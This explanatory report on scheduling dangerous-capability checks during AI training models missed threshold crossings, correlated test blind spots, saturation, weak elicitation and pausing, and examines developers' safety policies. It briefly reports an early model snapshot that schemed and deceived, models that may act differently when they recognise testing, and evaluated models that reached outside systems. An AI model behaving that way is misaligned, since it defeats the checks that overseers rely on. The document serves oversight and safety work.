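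**share missed = (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ F(t) dt**

Here *F(t)* is the probability that the delay time is shorter than *t*. If the delay time is always *B*, the share of crossings missed is zero when *T* ≤ *B* and 1 − *B*/*T* when *T* > *B*. With a 6x buffer and a check every 8x, even a perfect test would miss 14% of crossings, because some models would pass through the whole buffer between checks.

The delay time also depends on how well the inspector can detect the problem. Wang describes a car whose exhaust falls off because a bracket has rusted through. The driver gets almost no warning, but a mechanic looking under the car could have seen the rust weeks or months earlier. Similarly, if a test cannot detect a model until it is within 2x of the threshold, a 6x buffer shrinks to 2x. With a check every 4x, half of all crossings would then be missed. Barnett and Thiergart raise the worse possibility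 that a dangerous capability and its warning signs appear together, for example because both depend on the same underlying skill. The delay time would then be zero, and no schedule of checks could give advance warning.

A capability crossing, like the failure of a fire extinguisher, usually goes unnoticed until the next inspection. A developer that misses a crossing may therefore keep training, or release the model, without knowing that anything has gone wrong.

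Failures also differ in how much harm they do. In one of Wang's examples, inspectors notice 70% of the defects present, and each inspection or failure stops the plant for 30 minutes. Wang finds that weekly inspections are best. By the chapter's formulas, about 17% of defects still end in failure on that schedule, which is tolerable when each failure stops the plant for only half an hour. A developer worried about weapons should instead set a maximum acceptable chance of missing a crossing, then work out which schedule meets it.

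### A 6x buffer and a test that works 80% of the time

Inspectors do miss defects. Wang reports that none of the case studies using the delay-time model supported the assumption of perfect inspection. To allow for this, let *p* be the chance that a check notices a model inside the buffer. Divide the buffer by the interval, both in doublings, and call the whole-number part of the answer *n* and the remaining fraction *f*. At least *n* checks fall inside the buffer, and one more does so with probability *f*. If the checks make independent errors:

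**chance of a miss = (1 − p)ⁿ × (1 − f × p)**

Suppose the buffer is 6x (2.58 doublings), checks happen every 4x (2 doublings), and each check has an 80% chance of detecting the crossing, a figure invented for this example. Since 2.58 ÷ 2 = 1.29, one check is certain to fall inside the buffer, and there is a 29% chance that a second does too. The chance of a miss is 0.2 × (1 − 0.29 × 0.8), or about 15%.

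With a check every 2x, two checks always fall inside the buffer, and a third does with probability 0.58. The chance of a miss drops to 0.04 × (1 − 0.58 × 0.8), or about 2%. The next table gives the chance for other intervals and tests.

| Check interval | Checks inside a 6x buffer | Missed if a check notices 50% (invented) | Missed if 80% (invented) | Missed if 95% (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
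| 2x | 2 or 3 | 18% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 4x | 1 or 2 | 43% | 15% | 4% |
| 6x | 1 | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 8x | 0 or 1 | 57% | 31% | 18% |

A better test can make up for a longer interval, but only up to a point. At 8x, the 95% test still misses 18% of crossings, mostly because no check falls inside the buffer.

The formula depends only on the ratio of buffer to interval. A 40x buffer with a check every 4x therefore has about the same 2% chance of missing a crossing as a 6x buffer with a check every 2x. This assumes the test detects a model 40x below the threshold as reliably as one 6x below it. Warning signs are probably fainter further below the threshold, so widening the buffer may help less than the formula predicts.

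The 15% figure also assumes that the model gains exactly 4x between checks and that the buffer really is 6x wide. Both assumptions are optimistic:

- If post-training adds an invented 5x in every interval, the total jump is 20x. The chance that any check falls inside the buffer is then only 60%, and the chance of a miss rises to 52%.
- If the true buffer is equally likely to be 3x or 12x (invented), the chance of a miss is 37% in the first case and 7% in the second. The average is 22%, because the narrow buffer does more harm than the wide one does good.

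Maintenance engineers can reduce this second kind of uncertainty with data. *Developments in Delay Time Analysis for Modelling Plant Maintenance* (Christer, 1999) describes subjective ways to estimate the inputs, such as asking engineers how long a defect had been visible, and objective ones, such as studying records of past failures. Developers have few confirmed crossings to study, so they must rely much more on judgment.

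### When every check has the same blind spot

The drop from 15% to 2% depends on the checks missing a crossing independently of each other. Statistical Engineering's *Repeated Inspections* warns against assuming this. Two inspections that each find 90% of flaws will together find 99% only if their errors are independent, which they may not be when both inspections examine the same thing.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Analysis of Reliability and Effectiveness of Repeated Inspections*, using electromagnetic inspections of a titanium plate containing simulated cracks. They note that an inspector's earlier results may influence later ones, so they used a method that allows for correlated errors. They still recommend repeated inspections, as long as the analysis accounts for the correlation.

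In medicine, the effect can be large. *Age-specific sequence of colorectal cancer screening options in Germany* models people who have had five negative stool tests for hidden blood. If test errors are independent, doctors would need to perform between 818 and 1,312 colonoscopies to find one cancer among the men, depending on assumptions about how common the disease is and how fast it develops. Allowing for some people being less prone to bleed than others reduces the number to 308. At least two and a half times as many cancers then remain after five negative tests as under independence, because the test keeps missing the same people.

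For capability checks, the next table keeps the 6x buffer and the test's 80% detection rate but varies why the test misses the other 20%. In the middle row, the test can never detect 10% of dangerous models, and the remaining misses are independent. All these inputs are invented.

| Cause of the misses | Check every 4x | Check every 2x | Check every 1.4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 15% | 2% | 0.03% |
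| Half from a shared blind spot | 17% | 11% | 10% |
| All from a shared blind spot | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If all the errors are shared between checks, checking more often doesn't reduce the chance of a miss. If half are shared, no schedule can bring that chance below 10%. A model missed at one check is then also much harder to catch at the next. Every check would miss half of such models, so the second check catches only 44% of them, compared with 80% at the first check.

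Adding a second kind of test can reduce the chance of a miss more than checking more often. Suppose the developer keeps the 4x interval but runs two different tests on each snapshot and responds if either raises an alarm. Each test has the faults in the middle row, but their blind spots are unrelated. The chance of a miss falls to about 3%. Running just one of the tests every 2x would require the same number of tests but leave the chance at 11%.

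To find out whether two tests tend to miss the same models, a developer can run both on older models that later turned out to have the capability. If each test misses 20% of these models and the errors are independent, both tests should miss the same model only 4% of the time. If they miss the same model nearly 20% of the time, the second test adds little. A handful of suitable models will give only a rough estimate, but that is still better than assuming independence.

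### A model of tests with different levels of difficulty

The delay-time model treats a test as a single instrument with a fixed chance of success. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, instead model a whole set of tests, some for mild dangers and some for severe ones. They make three main assumptions:

- Danger varies along a single scale, and each test measures a particular level on it.
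- A test-sensitivity function, *r(y)*, gives the rate at which the tests detect that a model has reached level *y*.
- The developer's estimate of the danger is the highest level that any test detects.

They also assume that a model always fails tests for dangers beyond its true level. This excludes false positives, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

The chance of missing a threshold depends on how much testing covers the levels between the threshold, *y\**, and the model's true level, *yₜ*:

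**chance of a miss = exp(−∫ r(y) dy), integrated from y\* to yₜ**

If the sensitivity is constant at *k*, this becomes e^(−k × distance past the threshold). A model just past the threshold is easy to miss. As it moves further past, it can pass more of the tests, so the crossing is less likely to go undetected.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a danger scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. Danger rises by one level per time step, and strong testing is four times as sensitive as weak testing. Sensitivities of 2 for strong testing and 0.5 for weak testing reproduce their results. The chance that weak testing still hasn't detected the crossing by level 10 is e^(−0.5 × 5), or 8%.

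In the next case, the sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, as if nobody had built the harder tests. The weak tests now have only one level of useful coverage past the threshold, so the chance of a miss becomes e^(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4), or about 41%. In a third case, the threshold is above the level where sensitivity drops.

| Case | Missed with strong testing | Missed with weak testing | Average lag, strong | Average lag, weak |
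|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests cover every level | Almost none | Just under 10% | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps |
| Few tests above level 6 | About 10% | About 40% | Just under 0.5 steps | 1.3 steps |
| Threshold beyond the well-tested range | Over 80% | Over 80% | About 1 step | About 1 step |

The lag is the time between a crossing and its detection, so the average includes only crossings that the tests eventually detect. Removing the harder tests shortens the average lag for weak testing from 1.5 steps to 1.3, but only because many of the crossings that would have taken longest to detect now go undetected. A developer that tracks only the average lag could wrongly conclude that its testing had improved.

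The same formula gives the size of a buffer if we replace the capability threshold with the alert threshold. The chance that a model passes through a buffer of *B* levels without raising an alarm is e^(−k × B). Catching 95% of models in time requires a buffer of 1.5 levels with the strong tests and 6 levels with the weak tests. A buffer equal to the average lag would not be enough. With weak testing, a buffer of 1.5 levels would fail 47% of the time.

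In contrast to the 80% example, Bova and colleagues assume that repeating the same tests gives the same results, even as the AI model improves. A test that missed a skill at one check will miss it again at the next, so only tests for newly reached levels provide new information. More frequent checks can reveal a result sooner, but they cannot make up for missing tests. The developer would have to add new tests, whose results Bova and colleagues treat as independent of the old ones.

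Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a testing budget between the current level of danger and more severe levels. If the developer tests only near the current level, its estimates fall further behind the actual danger. If it tests only around a distant threshold, it cannot see the trend toward that threshold and may be unprepared when a model reaches it.

The sensitivities are illustrative and were not measured on any real set of tests. Bova and colleagues did not attempt a full case study because sensitivities are hard to work out from published evaluations. Real dangers are also hard to place on a single scale, since the worst may come from a combination of skills.

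Ignoring false positives makes frequent testing look better than it is. If a test had a hypothetical false-alarm rate of 5%, ten independent checks of harmless models would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Bova and colleagues separately warn that developers under deadline pressure may dismiss real warnings as false positives. Developers who are used to false alarms would find this easier to do.

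### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the best models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. To avoid this, Microsoft's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, allows a benchmark as an early indicator only if the best models typically score below 70%. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* recommends choosing tests that still separate stronger models from weaker ones, and replacing them with harder versions when they no longer do.

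By 2026, some of Anthropic's tests had reached this point. *Section 2*, which summarizes Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company concluded catastrophic risk was low but had to rely partly on judgment, because the model saturated many of the concrete tests. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals, tested on running a simulated influence campaign, had scored within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic cautioned that the test appeared to be saturated, which made the score hard to interpret.

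If the developer treats every high score as an alarm, saturation causes false alarms rather than misses. Misses become possible when the developer decides that high scores no longer mean much and relies on other evidence, such as expert opinion or the absence of problems with earlier models. If the same staff apply the same reasoning at every check, any mistake in that reasoning will affect every check.

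Saturation resembles the cases in which Bova and colleagues removed the harder tests. The developer may have many tests below the threshold but almost none that could show how far a model has gone past it.

### Weak elicitation

Poor elicitation creates a more direct kind of shared error. If evaluators use the same weak prompts, limited tools or small computing budget at every check, they will underestimate the capability of every snapshot.

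In the AISI cyberattack tests described earlier, raising the token limit had roughly the same effect as using 20x more training compute, or 14x at the low end. If a developer ran every check at the smaller limit while a serious attacker could afford the larger one, the checks would understate the danger by more than a 6x buffer covers. A model could then reach the threshold while still appearing to be outside the buffer, however often the developer checked it.

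Barnett and Thiergart argue that good elicitation is easier to justify for misuse than for harm a model might cause on its own. For misuse, evaluators can give themselves advantages over potential attackers, such as fine-tuning access and a version of the model without safety training. For autonomous harm, there is no human attacker to outdo, so evaluators have to get close to the limit of what the model can do, and they cannot easily know whether a better, untried method exists.

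The Frontier Model Forum recommends using the same prompting techniques for every model in a comparison. If those techniques are weak, every score will be too low, but the trend will still look reliable. The Forum also recommends comparing different assessment methods on the same model and checking whether a low score is just due to refusals. Those steps are more likely to reveal a weakness shared by all the tests than repeating the same test is.

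Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, a possibility Anthropic investigated in Claude Opus 4.6. This could distort every check in the same way.

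## Running a check during training and acting on the result

How much a check misses depends partly on how well evaluators prepare the model for it, and a model in the middle of training needs the most preparation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes most of the steps in running a check and acting on the result, from a quick first test to a decision by the chief executive. Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026, but the steps would suit any developer that tests unfinished models.

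### Choosing the snapshot

Before the run starts, the developer should decide how far effective compute may rise before each check, and save a snapshot of the model when it reaches that level. If evaluators are busy, they can test the snapshot later, but the wait counts toward the length of the check because the main training run continues in the meantime.

Testing one snapshot may not be enough, because post-training often produces several versions of a model with different strengths. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (2025) lists six: an early snapshot with minimal fine-tuning, two versions trained to help without refusing, two release candidates, and the final model. Some did better on weapons-related tests, others on cyberattacks or autonomous work. Anthropic considered the highest scores from any version when deciding which safeguards to apply.

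Using the highest score adds some caution. If six versions were equally capable and their scores differed only by chance, the highest would on average be 1.27 standard deviations above the true level. This partly offsets the tendency of tests to understate a model's capability, but it doesn't help if evaluators use the same weak prompts on all six.

Snapshots can also differ in behavior. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, advised Anthropic against releasing an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often. According to the system card, Anthropic believed it had largely corrected the problem in the released model. An early snapshot can therefore behave worse than the finished model even if it is less capable, so passing a capability check doesn't mean it is safe for staff to use.

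### Why an unfinished model looks weaker than it is

Part of the reason is the learning rate, which sets how much each batch of training data changes the weights. Developers keep it high for most of a run so that the model learns quickly, then lower it toward the end. While the rate is high, the weights keep overshooting good values, so loss drops noticeably once the rate comes down.

On the invented loss curve used earlier, L = C^(−0.1) + 1.5, a snapshot with a loss of 2.40 would have 2.9 times the effective compute of the last checked model. If a lower learning rate would reduce its loss to 2.35, that multiple would rise to 5.1 (both losses are also invented). Under a 4x rule, a full check would not yet be due based on the raw loss, but it would be overdue based on the corrected loss.

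To correct for this, the developer can copy the snapshot and train the copy a little further while lowering the learning rate. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* that lowering the rate over roughly the last 10% to 20% of training worked about as well as lowering it gradually throughout the run.

Suppose this extra training takes 10% of the compute that the snapshot has used. With checks at every 4x increase in compute and the last one at the end of the run, when the learning rate comes down anyway, the copies add only about 3% to the run's total compute. Time is a bigger constraint, because preparing the day-25 snapshot in the hypothetical 100-day run would take all the chips for two and a half days, or a quarter of them for ten. A developer that can't spare the chips could instead measure how much loss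 fell at the end of its previous run and apply the same correction, provided it hasn't changed its training method much.

The snapshot also lacks post-training. Version 2.2 required at least basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. Evaluators also had to assume that attackers might bypass the model's safety training or steal its weights, and to consider what a realistic attacker could add with fine-tuning, agent software and expert prompts.

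A few days of fine-tuning won't match weeks of reinforcement learning, so the developer needs to estimate the difference. It can apply the same short fine-tuning to an old snapshot of its previous model and compare that snapshot's performance with the finished model's. For example, if the old snapshot completes 20% of tasks after short fine-tuning and the finished model completes 35%, the finished model's odds of success are 2.15 times as high. If the new snapshot completes 25% of tasks after the same fine-tuning, multiplying its odds by 2.15 gives an estimate of 42% for the new model once finished. The estimate will be too low if post-training has improved since the previous model.

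### From the first tests to a decision

Once the snapshot is ready, evaluators run the quick automated tests. If the model has changed enough since its last full assessment, they also begin a new one.

In that assessment, evaluators have to explain the results as well as report them. Version 2.2 of the policy required them to check during testing that the results reflected the model's ability and not a fault in the test. A broken tool, a short time limit or a refusal can make a capable model fail, and reading a sample of failed attempts is an easy way to tell whether this happened. The policy also told evaluators to include findings from outside testers when available.

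Anthropic then asked its staff for informal forecasts of how much widely available elicitation methods might improve and how the model would perform on the same tasks when the next round began.

As an invented example, suppose that a model completes 5% of the tasks in a test, that the slope of its success curve is 1 per doubling of effective compute, and that the alert threshold is a 30% success rate. A 4x rise in effective compute would bring the model to 28%, just below the threshold. If better elicitation added the equivalent of another doubling, the model would reach 51%. The developer should therefore schedule the next check after a 2x rise rather than 4x, and start preparing safeguards now.

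The evaluators presented their findings in a Capability Report, where they had to argue that the model was far enough from the capability threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the argument succeeded. Before deploying the model, they had to share their decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the policy did not require either body's approval. The chief executive, one of the two decision-makers, was also responsible for the company's commercial results.

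These decisions rely heavily on judgment. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, it acknowledged that this ability was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. As an extra precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. The public version appeared five days after the model's release.

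The developer should record enough for someone else to check the decision later: which snapshot it tested, how far the model had moved since the last full assessment, what fine-tuning and computing budget the model had, the forecast, and the reasons for the decision. It should also record the dates it took the snapshot, got the results and acted on them, and the model's training compute on each date.

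### Whether to keep training during the check

Under Version 2.2, Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and make the decision within about a month of a model reaching the trigger, but it did not have to pause training in the meantime. The next table compares the effects of different choices for a 30-day check that starts on day 25 of the hypothetical 100-day run.

| Choice during the check | Growth in training compute | Doublings | Delay to the run |
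|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | None | 0 | 30 days |
| Continue up to 1.5x | 1.5x | 0.58 | 17.5 days |
| Continue up to 2x | 2x | 1 | 5 days |
| Continue without a limit | 2.2x | 1.14 | None |

A cap is a reasonable compromise if the safety buffer covers the growth the cap permits. Capping growth at 2x would delay the run by only five days, but would be little better than having no limit. A tighter cap or a pause makes more sense when the previous result was close to the alert threshold.

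The same month-long check would matter less if it started on day 70, because compute could grow only 1.4x before the run ended. But by then the model would be closer to its final capability, so further growth would be more likely to take it past the threshold.

A developer can also compare the model in training with an existing model whose required protections aren't ready, and pause training if their capabilities match, as Anthropic's 2025 policy required. Anthropic planned to warn its teams about such pauses and run exercises to prepare staff for them.

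This comparison can give an answer almost immediately because it uses only the loss measurements the developer already takes during training. But it works only after at least one model has been found to need the protection, and it doesn't account for improvements in post-training. If the new model's post-training will be worth twice as much as the old one's, the developer should pause when the new model reaches half the old one's effective compute.

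OpenAI combined several of these approaches in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on August 7 that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It began monitoring all use of Astra with tools and requiring its strictest security for work involving the model. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and it kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

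Eleven days after the finding, many of the affected workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. If training had continued without limits, a buffer that covered only testing time would have run out during this response. OpenAI also estimates that the ongoing monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors.

OpenAI has a much faster procedure for suspicious behavior. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A capability alarm takes longer to investigate, but a developer could likewise pause training by default unless it can rule out the danger by a set date.

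### Late checks, short tests and early use

Anthropic's review of its policy's first year is the clearest public record of missed requirements. It includes the three-day delay, the missing elicitation techniques and the unproven safety buffer described earlier. Anthropic had also replaced the tasks its policy specified for testing autonomy without updating the policy. It argued that the new tasks were better and that the old wording was ambiguous.

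Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk. It said it would systematically track gaps in elicitation and improve how it monitored compliance. It also doubled the time limit between checks and added flexibility to the policy. These changes may have improved the tests, but they also made it easier to comply. In 2026 the company gave staff more ways to report possible violations, which may reveal lapses that a management review would miss.

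Testing time has also become shorter. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test some models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. Greater efficiency could explain much of the time saved on routine tests, but faster software doesn't give human testers more time to find unexpected abilities.

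The article also raised concerns about testing earlier versions of a model than the one released to the public. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) states that the company ran its dangerous-capability tests on a near-final version, then improved how well the model followed instructions and formats before release. OpenAI considered the changes small enough for the results to remain valid, and told the *Financial Times* that its near-final versions were "basically identical" to the released ones. This is plausible for small changes, but METR's early experiment with GPT-4 found that post-training could greatly increase how many agent tasks a model completed, so the developer should repeat at least the quick tests on the final version.

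A check before release also comes too late to cover earlier use by staff. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company held Mythos back for four months for safety. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse by customers, but Anthropic's staff had access to an early version weeks before the release. For a threshold concerning theft or autonomous action, the developer would need to finish its capability assessment before internal use begins.

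In 2026, tests caused security incidents when the models being evaluated gained access to outside systems. In its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals, and that its monitoring had not covered every training run and internal use involving tools. It has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on its more capable models, and isolated risky work more strictly from the internet.

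### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment and was not responding to a particular incident. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from training and running models to projects that include alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*) and paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

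The delay gives Anthropic more time to prepare, but it doesn't by itself make the next jump smaller. At Anthropic's illustrative rate of 3x a year, algorithms become 1.14 times as efficient in six weeks, or 1.29 times if progress is twice as fast. If the next run still uses the planned amount of compute, the delay could leave the finished model further ahead of the last checked one. Moving researchers to safety work should reduce this effect. Anthropic should still base its check dates on the effective compute it expects in January rather than on its November plan.

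The delay may have little effect on the overall pace of AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since other research continues while the run waits. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates this postponement.

Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments can be right, since a delay can use up much of a company's lead while barely slowing the industry's progress. For a check schedule, it matters more whether the safeguards will be better in January.

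Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait after it trains each model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. This addresses the risk that a new model speeds up progress before anyone has assessed it properly. But 14 days is about half the time that version 2.2 allowed for a full assessment, so on that timetable the wait would end before the assessment was finished.

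The AI Futures Project expects this wait to have more effect than the pre-training delay if Anthropic keeps using it as AI takes over more research. It estimates that a 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed that legislation require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland calls the estimates for the longer wait highly uncertain. A 60-day wait would also leave enough time for a month-long assessment and some time to act on the result.

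*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out principles for legislation, proposes the wait. Lifland quotes and supports another of its proposals, which would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or begins using one internally. This would prevent unassessed internal use, but a company could still complete a long training run without a check along the way unless the law also required one.

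Amodei also wants the government to block training or deployment when a model reaches a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Lifland prefers a limit on the compute that companies can use for AI research. Such a limit would slow development even if the tests missed a dangerous capability, whereas a capability threshold works only if a check detects the capability. But a compute limit would also slow harmless research, and it wouldn't help a developer determine which safeguards a particular model needs.

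These measures only partly address an earlier criticism. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that companies needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. The 14-day wait is predictable, at least while the experiment lasts, but the delay to January was a one-time decision, and Anthropic will judge for itself whether to extend it.

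### Independent evaluators

Outsiders can verify a schedule more easily if they can see unreleased models and internal records. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it wants to narrow the gap between what evaluators know about its systems and what the company knows. Its other evaluators include SecureBio and Accenture.

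*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) says that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their reports.

OpenAI wrote in August that it intended to involve external organizations as its approach to safeguards developed.

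METR conducted most of its study of the pace of research at Anthropic before the October announcement. The study shows the benefits and limits of this kind of access. The team interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal performance data, but Lorica notes that it did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models. The team could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's Risk Report. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that describing the acceleration as "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's wording.

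Anthropic said its redactions of METR's evidence were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions about risk and had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material. It also published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what important evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgment of it.

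Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stresses that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervision because bank regulators can rely on serious government penalties. An evaluator inside a company can report that a check is late or that training has passed an agreed cap, but cannot stop the run. Publicity still gives the company a reason to comply, and Lifland supports Amodei's proposal to make such access a legal requirement. Access would be more useful for this purpose if the evaluators' agreements gave them the dates and results of every check, including those that found no problems.

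### Questions for judging a schedule

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| How far can a model improve before the next check? | The largest permitted rise in effective compute and the time limit, in the developer's safety framework |
| How close was the tested model to the released one? | The system card's list of snapshots, with scores for the tested and released versions on the same tests |
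| Did the evaluators prepare the snapshot properly? | The system card's account of fine-tuning, refusals, tools and token limits, and any correction for an unfinished learning-rate schedule |
| How far did training continue before the developer acted? | Training compute on the dates of the snapshot, the results and the decision, from the Capability Report or an embedded evaluator |
| Did staff use the model before its assessment was complete? | The date of first internal use and the date of the completed assessment, in the system card |
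| Was the last forecast accurate? | The predicted score in the previous assessment and the actual score in the latest one |
| Can someone outside the company report a late check? | The evaluators' terms of access, including their right to publish and any power the company has to redact or delay |
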